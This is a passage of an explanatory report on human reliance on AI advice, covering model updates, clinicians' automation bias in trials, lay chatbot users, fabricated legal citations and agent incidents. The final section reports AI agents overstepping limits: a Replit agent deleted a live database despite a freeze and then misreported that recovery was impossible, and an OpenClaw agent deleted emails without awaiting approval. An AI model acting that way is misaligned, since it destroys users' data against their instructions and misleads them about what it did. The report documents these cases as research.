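| | Labels accepted and right | Labels accepted and wrong | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| After a compatible update | 80% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
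| After an update with all errors on other objects | 65% | 15% | 0.2 cents |

In the last row, the worst case, Marvin is now right about every blue square and all its mistakes are new. The player loses almost everything they had been earning, even though Marvin has improved. After the compatible update, the player loses nothing and can raise their earnings to 3.4 cents by learning that large blue squares are now safe.

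The actual players followed this pattern. Compared with players whose Marvin never changed, those who got a compatible update earned more and those who got an incompatible one earned less. Their results stabilized as they learned the new boundary, but they had immediate feedback on every decision, whereas the doctor might have to wait weeks for it.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained simple prediction systems on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and measured the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also got right. This share ranged from 40% to 76% across predictions of reoffending, loan default and death in the hospital, even though the new systems were better overall. Most updates are smaller changes than this, so they may preserve more of the old system's correct answers.

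Developers can reduce the problem by adding a training penalty for mistakes on cases that the old system got right. In the researchers' tests, a moderate penalty preserved more of the old correct answers with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy penalty made the new system less accurate.

Newer LLMs can also do worse on particular tasks. In *EarthRecord*, GPT-6 Sol failed all three tries on 16 of the 226 questions, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 31. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore failed every try on at least 15 questions that GPT-6 Sol had answered correctly at least once. GPT-6.1 Sol was more consistent, with mixed results on 11 questions instead of 20, but part of that consistency came from failing the same questions on every try. The test did not involve users, so it cannot show whether anyone who switched versions mistakenly relied on the new one.

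Updates can also leave users too cautious. Gans points out that people who use an AI only where they believe it is reliable will not see it improve at other tasks. For this part of his argument, he assumes that updates never make an AI worse at anything, in which case users would only need to retry the tasks they avoid. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that users also need to recheck the tasks they trust an AI to do, and to try each task more than once, because a single right answer may have been luck.

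## How do clinicians respond when AI advice is wrong?

Clinicians should be better than most people at catching an AI's mistakes, because they are trained to judge the case themselves. A radiologist, for example, can check an AI's opinion of a mammogram by looking at the image. Researchers have tested how well this ability protects clinicians by observing them when they receive wrong advice, sometimes with errors planted on purpose. The results are easy to misread, because a clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have been misled or might have made the same mistake alone.

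### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what appeared to be an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

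| Radiologists | Number | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists had practiced for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and the very experienced ones for an average of more than 15 years, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The two groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more often than the right one.

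The ten correct suggestions at the start probably raised the radiologists' expectations. If a radiologist initially considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after ten suggestions they recognize as correct, their best estimate of the system's accuracy is 11/12, or about 92%. Over the next 40 mammograms, its actual accuracy was 70%. A radiologist who deferred to the system may therefore have reasonably believed it was more accurate than the experiment had made it. An update to a hospital's system could also leave its radiologists expecting too much, but they would not normally face such a sudden drop in accuracy.

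The figures may also differ in a hospital for other reasons. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The system was also wrong 30% of the time, which is unusually often. If these radiologists responded in the same way to a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would choose the right category for about 77% of mammograms instead of 62%. They might also check less carefully if errors were rare, and so catch fewer of them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats results from simulated reading experiments as hypotheses that need further testing.

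*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false AI alarms as unremarkable when they worked without the AI, but only 23% when they saw the alarms. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

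In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that training mattered. They asked 21 clinicians to assess children's records for signs of autism. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, trainees never reached the right answer, while fully trained clinicians did so 67% of the time. This comparison is weak because it involves only a few decisions.

Wrong advice can also affect where clinicians look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also paid less visual attention to these cases. This suggests that some of them never examined the cancer closely, rather than examining it and then accepting the AI's opinion.

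### Biased predictions for hospital patients

To show that wrong AI advice does harm, researchers need to know how well clinicians do without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two of the patients without AI to provide a baseline, according to HealthDay (2023).

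The clinicians also saw predictions from standard AI models and from systematically biased ones, which repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, such as overestimating the likelihood of one disease in a particular group of patients. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and the other 231 to see the predictions alone, The Hospitalist reports.

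Compared with clinicians' baseline accuracy without AI advice, standard predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not prevent this drop, even though a picture of what the model is using could in principle reveal that it is using the wrong information.

The clinicians were reading about patients rather than treating them, so they could not ask more questions or order another test. They also had less reason to be careful than they would with a real patient. The study shows that biased predictions can mislead clinicians, but not how often this happens on a hospital ward.

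### Wrong advice for physicians trained in AI

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

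Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians who got the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who got the flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Their top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

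These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the planted errors affected scores only on the other three cases, they lowered those scores by about 28 points.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. There was also no group without AI, so part of the 14-point difference could reflect the loss of good advice. A physician who needed ChatGPT's help to find a diagnosis would score lower without that help, even if they did not believe the flawed recommendation.

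### How often did wrong advice change a right diagnosis?

A trial with pathologists comes closer to answering this question, because each pathologist diagnosed every case both with and without AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight pathologists 658 lung tissue cases. The tasks included telling benign tissue from malignant and identifying where a tumor had started. The pathologists were randomly assigned to use the AI in either the first or the second of two rounds, which were at least four weeks apart.

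Across 5,264 pairs of readings, accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. In 477 pairs, the diagnosis was wrong without AI and right with it. In 32 pairs, it was right without AI and wrong with it.

The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, or 2.3%. This was what happened in those 120:

| Diagnosis with AI | Diagnosis without AI | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | 26 |
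| Same mistake as the AI | Right | 12 |
| Same mistake as the AI | Wrong | 81 |
| A different mistake | Right or wrong | 1 |

The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%), a rate comparable to the mammography results. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only the other 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

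The 77.5% figure overstates how often the AI led pathologists to give up a correct diagnosis. The 12 harmful readings were only 0.2% of all assisted readings, but this makes the pathologists look more resistant than they were, because they rarely had a correct diagnosis to give up. They were right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they gave up a correct diagnosis at least 31% of the time when the AI contradicted it.

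Even the 81 readings may have been harmful. A pathologist who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis might ask a colleague, but feel less need to if the AI agrees. Across the trial, the pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 when they had the AI. The trial did not test whether greater confidence would make them ask for fewer second opinions.

Pathologists can also change their minds without influence from the AI. Of the 32 pairs that went from right to wrong, 20 did so for reasons other than adopting an AI error. Some of the 477 improvements may also have been luck, although 20 is small compared with 477.

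### When clinicians ignore good advice

Most of the remaining mistakes in the pathology trial came from underreliance on the AI. With the AI's help, the pathologists still got about 437 readings wrong. The AI was wrong in only 94 of these, and in the other 343 or so it displayed the right answer. Following the AI every time would have produced an accuracy of 97.7%, six percentage points higher than the pathologists achieved with its help.

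Dermatologists resisted advice even more. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 223 dermatologists each classified 24 images of skin lesions, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answers. Their overall accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. Accuracy increased by 3% when the advice was right and fell by 7% when the advice was wrong.

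In 1,384 answers, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in 139 of these, or 10%. Schemmer and colleagues call this rate relative AI reliance, and it was about 30% among the people who judged hotel reviews in their study.

The reported changes in accuracy imply that the AI was right about 80% of the time. If the dermatologists' mistakes were independent of the AI's, then the AI was the correct one in about 70% of the cases where exactly one of them was right. Dermatologists who did not know how accurate the AI was could not have worked this out. But the dermatologists ignored 90% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake, so they missed most of the benefit they could have had.

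Researchers call the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice *algorithm aversion*. According to Medical Economics, it appears in roughly 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about both algorithm aversion and automation bias. A radiologist who discounts good predictions may miss a cancer that the AI found.

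Clinicians in the same study can both ignore good AI advice and follow bad advice. The dermatologists kept most of their own wrong answers, yet wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Urging them to be more skeptical might prevent some of those errors, but would probably make them ignore even more good advice.

### How the AI's error rate changes the net result

Whether AI advice helps overall depends on how much clinicians gain when it is right, how much they lose when it is wrong, and how often each happens. If g is the gain from good advice, l is the loss from bad advice and e is the AI's error rate, the average change in accuracy is

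(1 − e) · g − e · l

The gains and losses cancel out when e equals g / (g + l). A rough calculation for three of the studies gives:

| Clinicians | Gain from good advice (points) | Loss from bad advice (points) | Error rate at which they cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians | 4.4 | 11.3 | 28% |
| Dermatologists | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Pathologists | About 9 | 10 | About 47% |

For the hospital clinicians, good advice means the standard predictions with explanations, and bad advice means the biased ones.

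In all three groups, a piece of bad advice hurt more than a piece of good advice helped. AI can still improve average performance if it is right often enough, and the pathologists' AI, with an error rate of 2.3%, was easily accurate enough. However, the formula treats every mistake as equally serious, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test. It also assumes that clinicians would respond to advice in the same way if the AI's error rate changed.

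A model's error rate can vary greatly between tasks. Guo and colleagues also used their model to predict from a lung tumor whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, a task they did not include in the trial with pathologists. Among 386 consecutive patients, the model wrongly predicted spread in 95 and missed it in 8, an error rate of 27%. A pathologist who had come to trust the model on the trial's tasks could easily trust it too much on this one.

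The harm also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. In the trial, it mostly failed on cases that the pathologists found hard too, so they had few correct diagnoses to lose. If its 120 errors had instead fallen on typical cases, the pathologists would have been right without AI in about 100 of them. If they gave up a correct diagnosis 31% of the time, they would have lost about 31 instead of 12. If they matched the AI's mistakes 77.5% of the time, as they did overall, they would have lost about 77. Both figures are still far below the 477 improvements, but a less accurate AI that made errors on easy cases could do more harm than good.

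The gains also depend on the mix of cases. The pathologists' accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on tissue samples examined during surgery, but the researchers had chosen samples on which the original pathologists had expressed uncertainty. A typical week would include more straightforward cases, so the AI would have fewer mistakes to correct.

Experiments on cancer screening can use a very different mix of cases from the one radiologists see in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how radiologists respond to a high cancer rate and to AI, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. In real screening, radiologists find cancer in only about five or six of every 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images may be more suspicious of an AI's all-clear than one who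 expects it in almost none.

The best evidence on the overall effect of AI support in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. These figures reflect any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI misled them. But the trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so its results do not show how one radiologist responds to a wrong suggestion.

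### Does it matter who gives an opinion first?

Clinicians do not necessarily benefit from access to a capable LLM. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving a version of GPT-4 detailed instructions for collaborating with clinicians on a diagnosis. The clinician and the AI each assessed the patient, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each possible diagnosis. The clinician could discuss the case with the AI before giving a final answer.

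The trial included 70 US physicians. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before making their own. In the other, 43 physicians answered first using conventional resources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. The average scores were:

| Who made the assessment | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who consulted the AI after answering | 82% |
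| Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's care, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. Deference helps when the AI is better than the physician, as it was in the trial by Everett and colleagues. An AI that made more mistakes could reverse that trial's result, so the higher score when AI advice came first does not prove that this order is safer.

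When physicians answer first, their answers can influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and compared the physicians' three initial diagnoses with the AI's. The AI's assessment included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given the physician's answer, and in 3% when it had not. A physician might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation when the AI had partly repeated what the physician told it.

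When physicians consulted the AI after answering, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest. The researchers had not planted any errors, so the 12 declines, about 8% of the cases, arose in ordinary use. Some of the gains may have come from looking at the case a second time, which the study could not rule out because no group revised its answers without AI.

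Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial, which used the same cases and scoring. This is plausible because physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, and the AI alone also scored about the same in both. But the two trials enrolled different physicians and did not randomly assign them between the old and new designs.

### What did the clinicians believe about the AI?

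Most of these experiments measured what clinicians did, which does not by itself establish that they overestimated the AI. Dratsch and colleagues did ask the radiologists how accurate they thought the system was, and the dermatology study used questionnaires to measure participants' trust in AI.

Other trials measured related beliefs and attitudes rather than how often clinicians expected the AI to be wrong. The pathologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis, which is a belief about the patient rather than about the AI. Everett and colleagues found that the share of physicians open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99% after they tried it, but a physician can be open to using an AI and still have an accurate idea of how often it is wrong.

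The main results from Qazi and colleagues are diagnostic scores, so readers can only infer what the physicians believed about ChatGPT. Most of the physicians chose to consult it, which suggests that they expected it to be useful, but not that they expected it to be right every time. The drop in accuracy that Jabbour and colleagues found also doesn't directly show what clinicians believed.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and a reliability rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The accuracy figure may have corrected their expectations of the AI, and the ratings may have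 helped them decide which cases to check, but the trial cannot separate these effects because the physicians received both together.

Asking clinicians why they changed an answer gives more direct evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with an AI's output and gave a reason for each change. Their reasons for choosing a new category were split fairly evenly between seeing something they had overlooked until the AI pointed it out, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

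The residents may not have known exactly what influenced them. But if their explanations are accurate, the same advice can lead one reader to look at the image again and another to just feel more certain. Their final answers alone would not show which response each reader had.

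## What goes wrong when people rely on chatbots and AI agents?

Most people who ask a chatbot about a health problem can't check its advice against medical training, as a clinician can, and nobody else sees the answer before they act on it. In a 2026 poll by the health research group KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Among people who use AI this way, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

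### Medical advice for 1,298 people

The most direct test of this kind of use is a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors write ten medical scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each scenario could indicate.

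The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, played the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to it. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When given the scenarios directly, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants who used the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, naming a relevant condition in somewhat under half of cases (1.76 times the odds for LLM users). LLM users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

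The LLMs had an advantage in this comparison because they received the whole scenario at once, in the doctors' words. They may also have listed more conditions than the participants, who named 1.33 on average, and a longer list is more likely to contain a match. But the control group had neither advantage and still did better than the people who had an LLM.

### Where the right answers were lost

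Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see how much was lost at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| LLM named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Participant named one at the end | | | | Under 34.5% |

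The loss was about 26 percentage points before the LLM named anything relevant, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of LLM and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the LLM asked. The LLMs also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Elsewhere in the trial, two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

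The second loss happened after the LLM had already shown participants a correct answer. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The missing information suggests that participants misunderstood what the LLM needed from them. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. A user who expects a chatbot to ask too has no reason to volunteer a detail that seems irrelevant. The trial did not measure this expectation, though, and some participants may have left details out because typing them was a chore. One participant withheld information on purpose to test whether the LLM's suggestions were right.

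### What exam scores failed to predict

Hospitals, regulators and developers can also have wrong expectations. They may expect LLMs to give patients good advice because LLMs now do very well on medical licensing exams. To check this, Bean and colleagues tested the LLMs on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of exam questions. The LLMs mostly passed, but in several cases an LLM scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Across the 30 combinations of LLM and scenario, exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated.

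Replacing the participants with LLMs that played the patient did not solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did well on different scenarios than people did. They also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none.

The trial tested only three LLMs, so exam scores might still separate a very weak model from a very strong one. But it shows that a hospital could not have used those scores to predict how well patients would do with any of the three. To correct the two mistaken expectations, a user might need to learn which details to give the chatbot, while the hospital needs to test it with people before offering it to patients.

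### Are newer models better at this?

All three LLMs in the trial date from 2024, and newer models have more medical knowledge. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested 12 LLMs on 211 questions based on errors that LLMs had made in medical conversations. Three GPT-5 models answered at least 39% correctly, compared with at most 15% for GPT-4o. But the test involved no users, and a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

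In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer models ask for the information they need. In July 2026 they sent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scripted messages from four imaginary patients. One patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin, a combination that can be an emergency.

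In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also asked questions, but a patient who felt ill might stop reading before reaching them. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. When Hua and colleagues instructed the models to ask questions first, none opened with home-care advice, but only one asked about chronic illness or medication. Even without the instruction, the models did better once the danger was visible, correcting a patient's unsafe plan, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help, in 8 of 9 conversations.

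This was a small demonstration with no human users, and the four cases were designed to sound harmless at first. The result suggests that a user of a 2026 model may still have to know which facts to mention. Hua and colleagues also cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), which found that the product recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies.

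People do not seem to mind clarifying questions from a chatbot. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary LLM with a version that asked for missing context before answering, and preferred the second. The study did not measure whether they reached the right conclusion.

A much larger trial with newer models and real users has finished in China, but its registry entry includes no results. According to the entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people made a diagnosis unaided and then revised it with either DeepSeek or a search engine. Because everyone answered without help first, the trial can measure both overreliance and underreliance.

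Outside medicine, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed beginners who had either LLMs or only the internet. The LLM group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct materials about as often as the internet group. Between the second week and the eighth, the LLM group became less convinced that LLMs were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Anyone who decides whether to give staff or patients a chatbot without having used one for the same work is, like the internet group, judging its usefulness without experience.

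### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

In the medical trial, the LLMs often gave a right answer that people didn't use. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied the opposite case, in which the AI is almost always wrong and people are free not to answer. Over five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose these questions because the LLM in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. The results therefore don't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use, and several stronger models often answered most of the same questions correctly.

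In one of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The others had no money at stake.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

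People were more careful when money was at stake, but not nearly careful enough. With the AI, participants in the last row answered about 76% of the questions wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent. The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results. Without money at stake, the share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

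In a separate experiment in the series, again with no money at stake, confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without the AI to 75.9 with it. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But the participants did not know the tool was unreliable, and nobody told them when they made a mistake. Someone who expects an AI to be right about film trivia three times in four should answer nearly every question and feel about 75% confident, which is close to what the participants did. They may have been as willing as ever to admit ignorance but overestimated the AI. Repeating the experiment with people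 who know the AI's true accuracy would help show whether participants became less willing to admit ignorance or only misjudged the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested what happens when the advice is usually right.

### What "cognitive surrender" measures

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave coined the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave participants reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer, and used an AI that was right about half the time. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

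In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven such problems. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. On some problems, hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the tempting wrong answer. Participants who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. As with the pathologists who matched their AI's mistakes, the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to come up with the same wrong answer on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

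The chatbot also did more good than harm. A right answer raised participants' accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14, so on average the chatbot would have helped as long as it was wrong less than about 64% of the time. If it had been wrong on half the problems, participants would have averaged about 51%, slightly more than people working alone. The same calculation gave break-even error rates of 28% for the hospital clinicians and 30% for the dermatologists in the previous section.

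Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used the chatbot. Those who worked alone rated their confidence at 65.3%, and those with the chatbot rated theirs at 77.0%. The increase was not significantly smaller for people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot, so they seem not to have noticed how often it failed.

In another of the experiments, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they had got it right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious. But they solved only 45.5% of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it. The experiment combined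 payment with feedback, so it cannot show which helped.

Shaw and Nave infer surrender from participants' answers, which don't show how much participants thought before answering. A participant who checked the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading it.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers can check what a chatbot tells them about the law, and courts require them to, unlike a passenger such as the one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, who relied on a chatbot's account of the airline's refund policy. Yet lawyers keep filing documents that cite decisions no court ever made. A public database run by legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases with fabricated citations worldwide by the end of 2025, many involving people who represented themselves. It includes only cases in which a judge or tribunal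 addressed the problem, so it misses fabricated citations that nobody noticed.

Sanctions hearings are unusual because judges ask lawyers under oath what they believed about the AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made AI-fabricated citations famous, the lawyer Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research a brief that cited six nonexistent decisions. Schwartz testified that he thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. When he could not find one of the decisions himself, he assumed that ChatGPT had found it somewhere he could not search. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the decision was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the other side questioned them.

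Schwartz mistook the chatbot for a search engine, which can return an irrelevant case but can't invent one. A lawyer who expects a search engine's errors will check whether a case is relevant, but may never think to check that it is real.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He said he had written the brief himself, then used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and hadn't realized it might add invented material. He misjudged which task the chatbot was doing, as well as how well it would do it.

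Ignorance is a less convincing explanation in *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025. A lawyer at a large firm had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, despite a firm policy on the use of AI. The judge thought fines were not working as a deterrent, so she removed three lawyers from the case and referred the matter to the state bar.

Lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to say they did not know, because an honest misunderstanding looks better than carelessness. Schwartz's account is more believable than most because he gave it within months of ChatGPT's release and had tried, though badly, to verify the case. The same account is harder to believe from a lawyer in 2026, after years of publicity.

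### Agents that act without permission

A lawyer who gets an invented citation from a chatbot has a chance to catch it before filing, but an AI agent can do damage before its user sees anything. The user therefore has to judge both what the agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do, and an instruction in the chat might not change either.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to his posts, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then incorrectly told him that he could not restore the data.

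Lemkin expected the word "freeze" to work as it would with a human team or a conventional program. The agent received the instruction but still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically separate test databases from live ones and offer a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing their code. Masad's response implies that the agent's permissions, which Lemkin had not chosen, were part of the cause.

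The agent's wrong statement about recovery was a second hazard. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still get back. Users often ask an agent to explain what it has done, but the explanation is also LLM output and can be as wrong as any other answer.

Expertise does not prevent these mistakes. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had begun deleting emails from her inbox. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

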